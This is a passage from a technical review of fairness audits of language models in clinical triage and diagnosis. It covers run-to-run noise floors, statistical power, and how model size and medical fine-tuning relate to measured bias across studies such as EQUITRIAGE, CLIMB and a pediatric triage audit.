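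Another remedy is to run each case several times and take the majority answer. With five runs, this cut Haiku's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (95% interval 18% to 64%). In the laptop models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%. Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer, but poorly when the decision is close. If the chance of a yes is 90%, voting over five runs lowers the floor from 18% to about 2%, but if the chance is 60%, the floor falls only from 48% to 43%.

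Voting also distorts the effect the audit is meant to measure. A difference between 50% and 60% grows to 18 points after a majority vote of five answers, while a difference between 5% and 15% shrinks to about 2.5 points.

Few fairness audits report how much a model's answers vary when the same case is run repeatedly. The pediatric triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues is an exception. They ran 352 cases five times through each of ten models with sampling turned off, and seven models gave the same answers every time. One of the others, the pretrained version of MedGemma 4B, gave the same triage level all five times in only 3.72% of cases, or 13 patients. Pairs of its runs agreed 27.6% of the time and differed by 1.52 levels on average. Choosing among the five levels at random would give 20% agreement and an average difference of 1.6 levels, so the model's answers were only slightly more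 consistent than random choices.

Aljohani and colleagues left this model out of their bias results because they couldn't have separated a demographic effect from the noise. Rounding differences seem unlikely to cause so much variation, and sampling may have stayed on for this model by mistake. The instruction-tuned version was consistent in 97.8% of cases.

When a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, random variation can't explain a change in its decision after the prompt is edited. But the model may be reacting to the presence of extra words rather than their meaning. To check for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a small trial that included a version of each case with an irrelevant personal detail, the patient's eye color.

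Checking only whether a model's averages stay the same across runs is a weaker test than checking whether its answers to individual cases do. Omar and colleagues re-ran 100 emergency cases five times on nine models and found no significant difference between repetitions. But Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that individual answers can change often while the overall distribution stays stable. For example, a model could order the same number of scans in every run but for different patients.

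### What the blind prompt measures

EQUITRIAGE seems to include an unplanned measurement of how often a model answers the same text differently. For the "blind" prompt, Young and Matthews deleted the line with the patient's name, age and gender and changed any remaining pronouns to "they" and "their". The female and male versions of a case differ only in name, gender and pronouns, so blinding should make them identical. In the example in the paper's appendix, the records of Keisha and DeShawn differ only in the first line, which blinding removes. The models still answered both copies of each case, and the blind flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two answers differed.

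| Model | Flip rate: standard prompt | Flip rate: blind prompt | Direction ratio: standard | Direction ratio: blind (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 (0.71–2.20) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 (0.89–1.13) |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 (0.84–1.04) |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 (0.82–1.18) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 (0.94–1.04) |

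Young and Matthews treat blinding as a remedy for bias that helps some models and makes others worse. They don't say that the two blinded texts are identical, so treating the blind flip rate as a floor is an inference from their method. Two results support this inference. If the texts are identical, changes should go equally in both directions, and every model's interval for the blind direction ratio includes 1. Gemini also changed only 0.5% of its decisions, and it would probably have changed more if blinding had left many differences between the versions.

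On this reading, random variation alone could account for nearly all of DeepSeek's and Mistral's changed decisions and about half of GPT-4.1-Nano's. Gemini is the only model whose changes come almost entirely from the edits to the name and gender. The paper concludes that all five models are more sensitive to gender than random variation would explain, but that conclusion depends on the 5% limit, and DeepSeek's blind flip rate is more than twice that.

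Young and Matthews tested repeatability directly in one model. They gave Gemini 500 unchanged vignettes twice, and the level differed in 2 of 499 usable pairs, or 0.4%. They take this to confirm that the effects they observed reflect the input and not noise. The test ran on a different cloud service from Gemini's main run, but the result is close to the model's blind flip rate, so the conclusion is reasonable for Gemini. It can't be extended to the other four models because they weren't tested this way.

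The floor depends on the prompt as well as the model, so the blind figures can't simply be subtracted from the standard ones. Apart from sampling error, a flip rate can't be lower than the average floor under the same prompt, so Nemotron's floor was at most about 44% under the standard prompt, compared with 63.5% under the blind prompt. The difference may arise because the choice between levels is less clear without the patient's age. DeepSeek's floor could likewise be lower than 11.9% under the standard prompt. Running the standard vignettes twice without edits would measure the floor under that prompt directly, and Young and Matthews list repeat runs on the other models as a priority for future work.

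Nemotron's blind flip rate is also strangely high for temperature 0. Even a model that chose at random between two levels, with equal probability, would change its answer only 50% of the time. The cloud service may not have applied the temperature setting, which would be worth checking.

### DeepSeek's bias survives

DeepSeek's flip rate is almost the same with and without demographic details, but its direction ratio differs. Random changes should hurt women and men equally often, as they did under the blind prompt. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek changed about 1,120 decisions. If those changes had been random, the difference between the number that hurt women and the number that hurt men would typically have been about 33. The actual difference was about 410, which chance can't plausibly explain, even if it explains most of the individual changes.

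The formula shows how both can be true. DeepSeek's net disadvantage to women was 4.4 decisions in 100. A shift of 4.4 percentage points in every case would add only 0.044², or about 0.2 points, to the flip rate, which fits the gap between 11.9% and 12.0%. If the disadvantage came instead from a few patients whose level always changed, it would add the full 4.4 points. The results therefore hint at a small shift against women in many cases, provided that the floor is similar under both prompts.

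Young and Matthews's direction ratios for DeepSeek don't establish their conclusion that age carries part of the bias. The ratio was 1.25 when they removed the name and gender but kept the age, and 1.00 when they removed the age too, but the two figures come from different comparisons. The 1.00 measures repeatability, because it compares two identical blinded copies of a case, which should give 1 whatever the model's biases. The 1.25 compares each blinded case with the original, which still includes the patient's name and gender, so a bias triggered by the gender label could produce it even if age had no effect. Comparing two copies that both keep the age wouldn't isolate its effect either, because they would also be identical and should give 1, so finding out what age contributes requires changing the age itself.

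### Testing the direction of changes

The standard test for this kind of imbalance is McNemar's test. It ignores the pairs in which the decision stayed the same and treats each changed pair as a coin toss. If a model changes ten yes-or-no decisions and nine of the changes hurt women, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in either direction is about 2%. The test doesn't require an estimate of the floor, and one run of each version is enough. (For direction, Young and Matthews instead calculated intervals by resampling their pairs 10,000 times, which serves the same purpose. They used McNemar's test to compare the flip rates of different models.)

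McNemar's test is nearly useless on a small test set, however. If only four decisions change, all four would change in the same direction by chance 12.5% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated larger audits, using the variability they had measured in Haiku. In one version, the patient's group shifted the chance of a yes by ten percentage points in the same direction in every case. In another, it raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the rest. The table shows the share of simulated audits in which McNemar's test found a significant effect.

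| Cases | No effect | Ten-point shift, same direction | Ten-point shift, opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

An audit with 100 cases would miss a consistent ten-point bias more often than it detected it. Effects in opposite directions cancel out, so they are very hard to detect even with 300 cases. EQUITRIAGE found this pattern in GPT-4.1-Nano, which tended to disadvantage younger men and older women. Researchers can test such groups separately if they know which groups to compare. Otherwise they need to run both versions of each case many times and estimate the effect for each case.

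Bellibatlu and colleagues also describe a small trial that nearly misled them. It covered four cases with six decisions each. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of the 24 decisions, but 5 of 24 also changed in the control, where the description stayed the same. The control was itself flawed, because the model had refused one of the original requests and the researchers had reworded the prescribing prompt for the reference patient but not for the others. They therefore drew no conclusion about bias from the trial. They now recommend running the versions in random order, repeating each one, and reporting a separate noise floor for every decision.

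### CLIMB's 199 cases

Sample size is a serious limitation of CLIMB's diagnosis test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that its changes in recall were not statistically significant. They suggest that this may be because they altered only a few words in each case, but the small number of cases is an equally good explanation. They don't report how much the change in recall varied from case to case. If its standard deviation was 20 percentage points, the margin of error with 199 cases would be about 2.8 points either way. For ten of the 13 models, recall changed by less than that when the patient was changed to female. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 1,500 cases.

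They also report no repeat runs, so the size of the random variation is unknown. Random variation inflates a flip rate but not a change in average recall, where gains and losses tend to cancel. It still makes the average less precise.

The most suggestive evidence of bias is that recall fell for the female version in 11 of the 13 models, and also in 11 of 13 when Zhang and colleagues excluded the cases with a male-only diagnosis. If each model were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the models aren't independent, because they were all tested on the same 199 cases and several started from the same base model. A few awkwardly edited notes could therefore have lowered recall in nearly all of them.

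## Comparing smaller and larger models of the same family

In published comparisons, bias rises with model size in some families and falls in others, and within one family the direction can depend on which score is used. A hospital therefore can't count on a larger model to treat patients more equally, even though larger models usually do better on medical tasks.

### CLIMB's comparison from 2024

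Zhang and colleagues tested three model families in more than one size. The models are now old, but few other studies report both an association score and a decision score for each size. The last column of the table gives the average absolute change in recall across all six altered versions of a case.

| Model | Parameters | AssocMAD | Change in recall, female version (points) | Average size of change, all six versions (points) |
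|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 | 7B | 0.29 | −3.53 | 0.95 |
| Mistral v0.1 (8x7B) | 46.7B | 0.54 | −0.38 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA 2 | 7B | 0.77 | −0.36 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 2 | 13B | 0.97 | −0.59 | 0.28 |
| LLaMA 2 | 70B | 0.45 | −0.32 | 0.36 |
| LLaMA 3 | 8B | 0.36 | −1.05 | 0.51 |
| LLaMA 3 | 70B | 0.49 | +0.39 | 0.18 |

Zhang and colleagues write that larger models did not outperform smaller ones on AssocMAD, and that added size may even make bias worse. Their examples are the 8x7B Mistral, the 13B LLaMA 2 and the 70B LLaMA 3, which all did worse than the smallest model in their family. They don't mention the 70B LLaMA 2, which did better and has the lowest score in its family. Their more cautious statement, that size alone doesn't necessarily reduce bias, is correct.

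Even the LLaMA 2 result depends on the choice of names. With only the one or two most popular names in each group, the 70B model scores worse than the 7B, but it scores better when the third name is included.

Models of the same size can also differ a lot. Versions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of the 7B Mistral score 0.29, 0.20 and 0.41. The gap between versions 0.2 and 0.3 is almost as wide as the gap between the 7B and 8x7B models, so the developer's changes between those versions affected the score about as much as a sixfold increase in parameters.

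The decision scores show the opposite pattern from AssocMAD. In the Mistral and LLaMA 3 families, the largest model has the higher AssocMAD but the smaller changes in recall. In LLaMA 2, the 70B model has a lower AssocMAD than the 7B but slightly larger changes in recall. This is weak evidence about size, because none of the changes in recall were statistically significant and the LLaMA 2 differences are only about a tenth of a point. Still, a lower AssocMAD alone is not a good reason to choose a smaller model for diagnosis.

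The models in each family also differ in accuracy. The published percentages imply that the two Mistral models found about 23% and 35% of the recorded diagnoses, and the two LLaMA 3 models about 34% and 48%. A hospital choosing between two models of the same family would weigh a large, clear gain in accuracy for everyone against small, uncertain differences in bias.

### The 2026 pediatric triage audit

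Aljohani and colleagues tested ten open models on two sets of cases. One set has 352 visits to a children's emergency department. They selected these from about 117,600 visits because the notes were fairly complete. The other set has 245 teaching cases in the style of the ESI handbook.

Each model first assigned an ESI level to the case as written, then to the same case with one added phrase, such as a statement that the family needs an interpreter. The 39 phrases covered 18 characteristics, ranging from race to how crowded the department was. The prompt told the model to ignore almost all of them. For their main results, Aljohani and colleagues used only the seven phrases about race and language and the eight about insurance, income, neighborhood and housing, since none of these should change how urgently a child needs care.

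This design compares cases with and without an added phrase, rather than two groups of patients. The 7B Qwen2.5 changed its decision in 19.0% of hospital cases when the phrase described the child as Black, and in 15.9% when it described the child as white. Most of these changes probably have little to do with which group the phrase names. The results below therefore measure how easily added personal details change a model's decisions, and bias against a particular group is only part of that.

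| Decisions that stayed the same | Hospital: race, language | Hospital: social circumstances | Handbook: race, language | Handbook: social circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80.8% | 83.2% | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.2% | 74.2% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.3% | 41.4% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.2% | 43.2% | 73.7% | 72.4% |
| MedGemma 4B | 87.4% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
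| MedGemma 27B | 59.5% | 59.0% | 70.6% | 67.6% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 28.3% | 29.3% | 25.4% | 27.7% |

The larger Qwen model was less stable than the smaller one on hospital cases and more stable on handbook cases. Aljohani and colleagues give no margins of error. The gap of 3.6 points for race and language on the hospital cases could be chance, because seven phrases added to one case provide much less evidence than seven separate cases would. The gap of 9 points for social circumstances is less likely to be chance.

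The direction of the changes slightly favors the larger Qwen model. When the phrase concerned race or language, the 14B model lowered the child's urgency in 6.8% of hospital comparisons and 2.1% of handbook comparisons, against 10.0% and 8.6% for the 7B. The 14B model raised urgency more often than the 7B in both sets. Since undertriage is usually the more dangerous error, a hospital could reasonably prefer the 14B model even though it changed more decisions. When the phrase concerned social circumstances, the 14B model lost this advantage on the hospital cases, and both models lowered urgency in about 12% of comparisons.

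The larger GPT-OSS model was slightly more stable in all four columns. It also made fewer large changes on the hospital cases. With phrases about race or language, it changed 19.7% of decisions by more than one ESI level, compared with 31.2% for the smaller model.

MedGemma shows the opposite pattern, with the 4B model far more stable than either 27B model. But the text-only 27B model's results are too strange to accept without checking. On hospital cases with a race or language phrase, its answer moved by more than one level 54.9% of the time. Two levels picked at random from the five would be that far apart only 48% of the time. Yet the model gave the same answer in all five runs when the text didn't change. A fault in the prompt or in the software that reads the answers seems more likely than an extreme sensitivity to race, and the raw answers would probably show which explanation is right.

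Two of the audit's tables also contradict each other. In the first, the text-only MedGemma changed about 71% of its decisions on the 15 phrases covered. Even if it changed no decisions on the other 24 phrases, its overall rate across all 39 would be at least 27.4%. But in Aljohani and colleagues' table of overall rates, only GPT-OSS 120B and the other 27B MedGemma are above 26.7%.

The overall table may use a different mix of cases. It lists a rate of 16.0% for the 7B Qwen, while the model's 39 separate rates on the hospital cases average 19.7%. A different mix can't be the whole explanation, though, because the handbook figures for the text-only MedGemma lead to the same contradiction.

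The two tables support opposite conclusions about size for GPT-OSS. In the overall table, the 120B model changed 40.8% of its decisions and the 20B model at most 26.7%, so the larger model looks much less stable. If both tables describe the hospital cases, the 20B model changed its decisions in response to about 58% of phrases about race, language or social circumstances but no more than 7% of the rest, which include arrival by ambulance and concerns about safety at home. That difference is hard to believe, so the GPT-OSS pair is poor evidence about size in either direction until Aljohani and colleagues resolve the discrepancy between the tables.

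### Adult emergency cases and exam questions

Omar and colleagues concluded in the first version of their study that model size did not affect bias, but they describe no statistical test of the effect of size, and their scores differ between models of the same family. The table gives their bias scores in percentage points, averaged over the labeled groups.

| Question | Llama 3.1: 8B / 70B | Qwen 2: 7B / 72B | Gemma 2: 9B / 27B |
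|---|---|---|---|
| Triage urgency | 0.7 / 2.1 | 1.0 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 1.2 |
| Further testing | 1.0 / 1.2 | 0.9 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 0.7 |
| Treatment setting | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.7 / 1.7 | 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Mental health assessment | 8.7 / 6.5 | 21.7 / 25.0 | 2.2 / 11.4 |

Random variation could explain most of the first three rows. The score omits the direction of each difference, so noise always raises it above zero. If a model gave a different triage answer in 10% of repeated runs, its average score over 500 cases would be about 1.1 points even with no bias.

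The last row is harder to explain this way. The larger Gemma model's score for mental health assessments is five times the smaller one's, while the larger Llama model's score is lower than the smaller one's. Bias appeared at every size, as Omar and colleagues say, but something that changes along with size clearly made a difference in Gemma, and the direction of the difference wasn't the same in every family.

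In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) scored eight models for fairness, from 0 to 1 (fairest), on 12 datasets from medicine, law, hiring and other fields. The models included LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On the six datasets where biased answers could do the most harm, they report averages of 45.7%, 46.8% and 45.5% respectively for these three models, and conclude that fairness stays roughly flat as size increases. The underlying scores actually average 42.0% for the 3B model and 44.5% for the 8B, but the conclusion still holds with these corrected averages.

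The average is flat because large changes on individual datasets cancel out. On a mental health dataset, the score falls from 0.64 for the 1B model to 0.20 for the 3B and 0.12 for the 8B. On a hiring dataset, it rises from 0.13 to 0.22 to 0.47 across the same three models. Refusals distort the mental health result, because the 3B model gave no answer to more than 6,200 prompts and each empty answer lowered its score.

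Only two of the 12 datasets involve medical decisions, and one of those tests the effect of misleading hints in the question rather than the patient's identity. The other consists of clinical exam questions with the patient's gender and ethnicity changed. On these exam questions, the three LLaMA models score 0.28, 0.18 and 0.35, so the middle-sized model does worst. GPT-4.1 scores 0.36 and GPT-4.1-mini scores 0.64. OpenAI doesn't disclose either model's parameter count, but the mini version is presumably smaller.

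### Models that write patient records

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked seven open models from three families to invent patient records of the kind a medical school might use for teaching. Each model wrote 1,000 records for each of 20 diseases, for a total of 140,000. Huang and colleagues then compared the sex and race of the invented patients with US figures for each disease.

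The larger models usually exaggerated the difference between the sexes more than the smaller ones did. The table gives two examples. It leaves out records that don't state the patient's sex, which the published percentages include.

| Model | Hypertension: male | Rheumatoid arthritis: female |
|---|---|---|
| US patients | 52% | 74% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 51% | 81% |
| Qwen 7B | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen 14B | 98% | 99% |
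| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 88% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96% | 99.9% |
| Yi 6B | 95% | 75% |
| Yi 34B | 95% | 99% |

Yi 34B seems more biased than Yi 6B on hypertension only because the published figures include records that give no sex. In those figures, 81.0% of Yi 6B's patients are male, against 93.8% of Yi 34B's, but 14.3% of Yi 6B's records don't specify sex. Among the records that do, both models make about 95% of the patients male. For rheumatoid arthritis, the effect of size remains when the incomplete records are left out, with Yi 6B close to the real figure and Yi 34B far from it.

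Huang and colleagues conclude that bias escalated notably with size, but report that the trend for sex was not statistically significant. The smaller model was sometimes more biased. For Huntington disease, which affects men and women equally, 87.9% of Qwen 7B's records are of men, compared with 75.1% of Qwen 14B's. The two Yi models erred in opposite directions on race, with Yi 6B's share of Black patients averaging 17.0 points too low over the 20 diseases and Yi 34B's averaging 14.9 points too high.

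These results are still the best evidence that larger models can be worse in one respect. A plausible explanation is that a larger model has learned more firmly what a typical patient looks like, and describes that patient nearly every time. This would be a serious fault in teaching material. The results are weak evidence about triage or diagnosis, where the model is given a patient's details instead of inventing them.

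### A workplace audit in which larger models did better

Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) studied fairness outside medicine in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. They tested 18 models that judge how well call-center staff handle customers, using 3,000 real transcripts and changing details such as the employee's name, past performance or politeness. The models reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of their yes-or-no judgments. They found that larger models with stronger alignment (more training to behave as their developers intend) were fairer.

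If the larger models also had more alignment training, the comparison can't show whether size or training reduced the flip rate. The task is also quite different from a clinical one. The result is a reason not to assume that size makes bias worse in every setting, but it isn't evidence that a larger triage model would be fairer.

### Why size is rarely the only difference

Models in the same family don't always have the same training. Mekky and colleagues say that comparing the LLaMA models in HALF isolates the effect of scale, but the 8B model is from version 3.1 and the two smaller models are from version 3.2. Meta made the smaller models by pruning the 8B model and training the pruned versions to imitate larger models. Some of their biases may come from those larger models, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of size.

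In the triage audit's Qwen pair, the 7B model is only pretrained, while the 14B model is instruction-tuned. The prompt includes an instruction to disregard race and insurance, and the two models may respond to it differently because only one was trained to follow instructions. The results can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of doubling the parameters.

Parameter counts can also mislead, because GPT-OSS and the 8x7B Mistral are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 8x7B Mistral uses about 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters, GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5.1 billion, and GPT-OSS 20B uses about 3.6 billion. The larger GPT-OSS therefore has nearly six times as many total parameters as the smaller one but uses only 1.4 times as many per token. Both counts matter, since the total affects how much a model can store and the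 number in use affects how much computation it does per token.

Researchers may also have to compress a large model to run it. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 70B model needs about 140 gigabytes, more than most graphics cards can hold. Quantization compresses the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, and at 4 bits it needs about 35 gigabytes. The rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities, which can change its answer in a borderline case. If a researcher compresses the 70B model but runs the 7B version in full, the comparison measures the effects of both compression and size.

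The answer format can also favor models of one size. Small models more often leave out required information. Qwen 1.8B, for example, omitted the patient's sex in 8% to 20% of its records for most diseases. Some models refuse sensitive questions, and some write out their reasoning before they choose a level. These differences affect which answers a researcher can score, and dropping the unusable ones may leave each model with a different set of cases.

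Finally, a weak model can look fair because it ignores the details of the case. Aljohani and colleagues checked for this in their two 7B Qwen models by adding clinical findings that should raise urgency. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the ordinary 7B model raised its urgency level in 85.8% of cases, so it was clearly using the text. They report no such check for the 4B MedGemma or any of the larger models, so it is unclear whether the 4B model's stability is a strength.

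### A comparison that would isolate size

Isolating the effect of size requires at least four models of different sizes from one developer, all trained on the same text in the same order and by the same method. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained its Pythia models this way, in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They would suit an association test like CLIMB's, but they are too weak for a realistic triage test. For that, researchers would need a developer to release a stronger set trained this way, or at least to document how training differed between sizes.

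Researchers should compare pretrained models only with other pretrained models, and instruction-tuned models only with other instruction-tuned models. Every model should run at the same numerical precision, with the same prompt and temperature. With open models, researchers could avoid problems with answer formats by reading the probability each model gives to the five Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels. This also reveals small shifts that don't change the final answer. If they have to use written answers, they should report how many were missing or unreadable at each model size.

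Each model also needs two controls on the same cases. The first is a repeat run without any edits, to measure how much its answers vary when the input stays the same. The second is a run with an edit that should change the answer, such as introducing a dangerous vital sign.

The number of cases should depend on the difference researchers want to detect. Suppose two models each change their decision in 12% of pairs, as DeepSeek and Gemini did in EQUITRIAGE, and their changes are independent. An audit would need about 4,700 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in their net disadvantage to women. EQUITRIAGE has enough cases to do this. With 352 cases, as in the pediatric audit, the difference would have to be about seven percentage points to have the same chance of being detected.

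Even a perfect test of one family would describe only that family. Training involves chance, from the starting values to the order of the text, so two models of the same size and recipe may end up with different biases. Developers could measure this variation by training a small model several times, but doing so with the largest models would cost too much. Testing more families is the practical alternative. If size had no effect and bias were equally likely to rise or fall from the smallest model to the largest, bias would move in the same direction in all three of three families one time in four, but in all six of six families only one time in 32.

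## Comparing models with different training

Extra training on medical text has raised bias scores for some models and lowered them for others. Several of the most striking scores come from models that can hardly do the task. Training on one specific task has had better results. In the pediatric triage audit, added personal details changed a model's decisions two-thirds less often after this training, and the model still reacted to signs of danger.

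### CLIMB's medically adapted models

Zhang and colleagues tested four medically adapted models and the general models they were adapted from. The table gives each model's AssocMAD (how unevenly it links diagnoses to names from different groups) and its recall for the original male patients. The last two columns give the change in recall when the patient was changed to a woman, first in percentage points and then as a percentage of the original recall.

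| Model | Starts from | AssocMAD | Recall | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral v0.1 7B | – | 0.29 | 23.16% | −3.53 | −15% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral v0.1 7B | 0.32 | 20.34% | −4.30 | −21% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | – | 0.77 | 26.54% | −0.36 | −1% |
| Meditron 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | 0.20 | 1.38% | +0.54 | +39% |
| Asclepius 7B | LLaMA 2 7B | 0.67 | 3.35% | −2.14 | −64% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | – | 0.36 | 34.25% | −1.05 | −3% |
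| OpenBioLLM 8B | LLaMA 3 8B | 0.55 | 5.15% | −4.90 | −95% |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM have a higher AssocMAD than their base models, while Asclepius's is slightly lower and Meditron's is much lower. But Asclepius scores higher than its base model, LLaMA 2, when only the most popular name in each group is used (0.97 against 0.76) or only the top two (0.77 against 0.55). The other three differences keep their direction however many names are used. BioMistral's difference is tiny, which isn't surprising, because its developers finished by merging the adapted model with the original Mistral.

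Meditron's drop is by far the largest, but CLIMB compares it with the instruction-tuned chat version of LLaMA 2, whereas Meditron's developers started from the pretrained version. Chat training tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer continuations, which could make a few names much more likely than the rest and raise AssocMAD. Part of the gap may therefore come from LLaMA 2's chat training rather than Meditron's medical training, and testing the pretrained LLaMA 2 would show how much.

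The lower scores also show no sign of reflecting medical knowledge. CLIMB has two scores for matching sex-specific diseases to the right names, and a model that ignores the diagnosis totals about 1 across them. Meditron and Asclepius both total 1.00, and LLaMA 2 totals 0.99. OpenBioLLM totals 0.77, lower than LLaMA 3's 0.83.

### Scores from models that can hardly do the task

When the patient was changed to a woman, Meditron's recall rose from 1.38% to 1.92%, and LLaMA 3 70B's rose from 47.80% to 48.19%. The two models look about equally fair if the change is measured in percentage points (0.54 and 0.39). If it is measured relative to the starting recall (39% and 0.8%), Meditron looks almost 50 times as biased, because its starting recall is much lower.

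Suppose each of the 199 admissions had ten recorded diagnoses, or 1,990 in all. Meditron would then find about 27 of them for the men and 11 more for the women. LLaMA 3 70B would find about 951 for the men and 8 more for the women. (This is only a rough picture, since CLIMB averages recall over five levels of the diagnosis catalogue.)

A change in points makes a weak model look better than it is, because the model has little recall to lose. Meditron could miss every diagnosis in every woman and its score would fall by only 1.38 points, less than half of Mistral's drop. A change in percent can exaggerate the effect instead, since a few lucky matches produce a large percentage change when the starting recall is tiny. Neither measure is much use without the original recall, which Zhang and colleagues give in an appendix.

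Zhang and colleagues conclude that medically adapted models are more sensitive to demographic details than their base models. The results for OpenBioLLM and Asclepius seem to support this most strongly, but they follow an odd pattern across the six altered versions.

| Version of the patient | Asclepius: recall | OpenBioLLM: recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.35% | 5.15% |
| Female | 1.21% | 0.25% |
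| Black | 1.26% | 0.04% |
| Hispanic | 1.34% | 0.04% |
| Asian | 1.31% | 0.05% |
| On Medicaid | 4.89% | 6.24% |
| On Medicare | 5.26% | 6.63% |

In both models, recall drops to nearly the same level for all four changes of sex or ethnicity, and rises for both changes of insurance. This seems more likely to come from a difference in how the researchers ran or scored the two batches than from bias. For example, the models might have written their lists in a form that the matching software could read in one batch but not the other. Bias would explain the pattern only if each model reacted almost identically to women and to three ethnic groups, and did better than usual for people on low incomes.

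BioMistral is the only adapted model with a recall close to its base model's. It lost 0.77 points more than Mistral when the patient's gender was changed to female, and neither model's change was statistically significant. CLIMB therefore contains one usable comparison of diagnosis decisions before and after medical training, which gives very little evidence about the effect of that training.

Triage scores have a similar weakness. A model that puts every patient at level 2 never changes its decision, so its flip rate is zero. Because it marks everyone as urgent, the share marked urgent, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the same for women and men. The model would pass nearly every fairness test in use, but it would be useless for triage because it doesn't distinguish more urgent patients from less urgent ones.

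In the pediatric triage audit, the medically adapted model MedLLaMA2 7B kept its decision on hospital cases after 89% of added phrases about race or language and 93% of those about social circumstances. Only the model that Aljohani and colleagues had trained themselves was more stable. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, reports accuracy at the same children's hospital. When MedLLaMA2 read short summaries, it disagreed with the nurse in 82.86% of cases, while picking one of the five levels at random would give 80% disagreement. In 77.43% of cases, it chose level 1 or 2 for a child whom the nurse had placed at level 3, 4 or 5. Much of its stability probably comes from rating most children as urgent whatever the text describes.

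The 4B MedGemma, whose stability in the audit was hard to interpret, made the opposite error, rating 57.55% of children less urgent than the nurse had. That figure is less reliable, because the model's percentages are consistent with either 139 or 278 of its 353 answers being readable, but it is a reason to doubt that the model's stability is a strength.

### Models that give everyone the safe answer

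Adappanavar and colleagues use the term safety-default collapse for a model giving nearly every patient the same cautious answer. The cautious answer is yes in their triage test, which asks whether a patient needs immediate intervention, and no in their opioid test, which asks whether the patient should get the drug.

They detect it by comparing accuracy on the two kinds of case:

accuracy skew = accuracy when the right answer is no − accuracy when the right answer is yes.

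Skew is −1 for a model that always answers yes, +1 for one that always answers no, and about 0 for a balanced model. The untuned models' skew was often above 0.75 or below −0.75. The right answer is yes in about half the cases in each test, so a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time.

Adappanavar and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of the task. On their fairness score, 1 is the fairest.

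| Task and model | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Fairness: before | Fairness: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Mistral | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Triage, BioMistral | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Triage, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Triage, BioLlama | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Opioids, Mistral | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Opioids, BioMistral | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
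| Opioids, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Opioids, BioLlama | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Accuracy rose in all eight rows, but fairness rose in only four and fell in the other four, though BioLlama's fall on opioids was only 0.002. Adappanavar and colleagues describe accuracy and fairness as mutually reinforcing, which is too optimistic. Average fairness rose only from 0.72 to 0.74, while individual models gained or lost as much as a quarter of the scale.

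Mistral's triage result shows why comparisons should account for a model's performance before fine-tuning. At that stage, Mistral was the fairest of the four models, but its accuracy was close to chance. Once it began to distinguish urgent patients from the rest, its fairness score fell by 0.24. One of the study's tables gives the starting score as 0.716, which makes the drop look much smaller, but three others give 0.916, so the lower figure is almost certainly a misprint.

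A collapsed model doesn't always get a good fairness score here, because the score uses the model's probability of answering yes and not just its answer. BioMistral was no more accurate than Mistral on triage, but its fairness score was only 0.47. Its probabilities evidently changed with the patient's race and gender even if its final answer rarely did, and a flip rate would have missed this.

Adappanavar and colleagues also combine fairness and accuracy into one figure, the harmonic mean, so that a useless model can't score well:

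combined score = 2 × accuracy × fairness ÷ (accuracy + fairness).

The protection is weak when half the correct answers are yes. A model that answered yes to everything would have an accuracy of 0.5 and, because its answers would not differ between groups, a fairness of 1. Its combined score would be 0.67, higher than any of the four untuned models achieved on triage.

These results also include a direct comparison of Mistral with its medical version, BioMistral. On triage, BioMistral is much less fair than Mistral before fine-tuning and slightly fairer after it. On opioids, BioMistral is fairer before fine-tuning and less fair after it. Even within one study, whether medical training made this model fairer depends on the task and on whether the model was fine-tuned.

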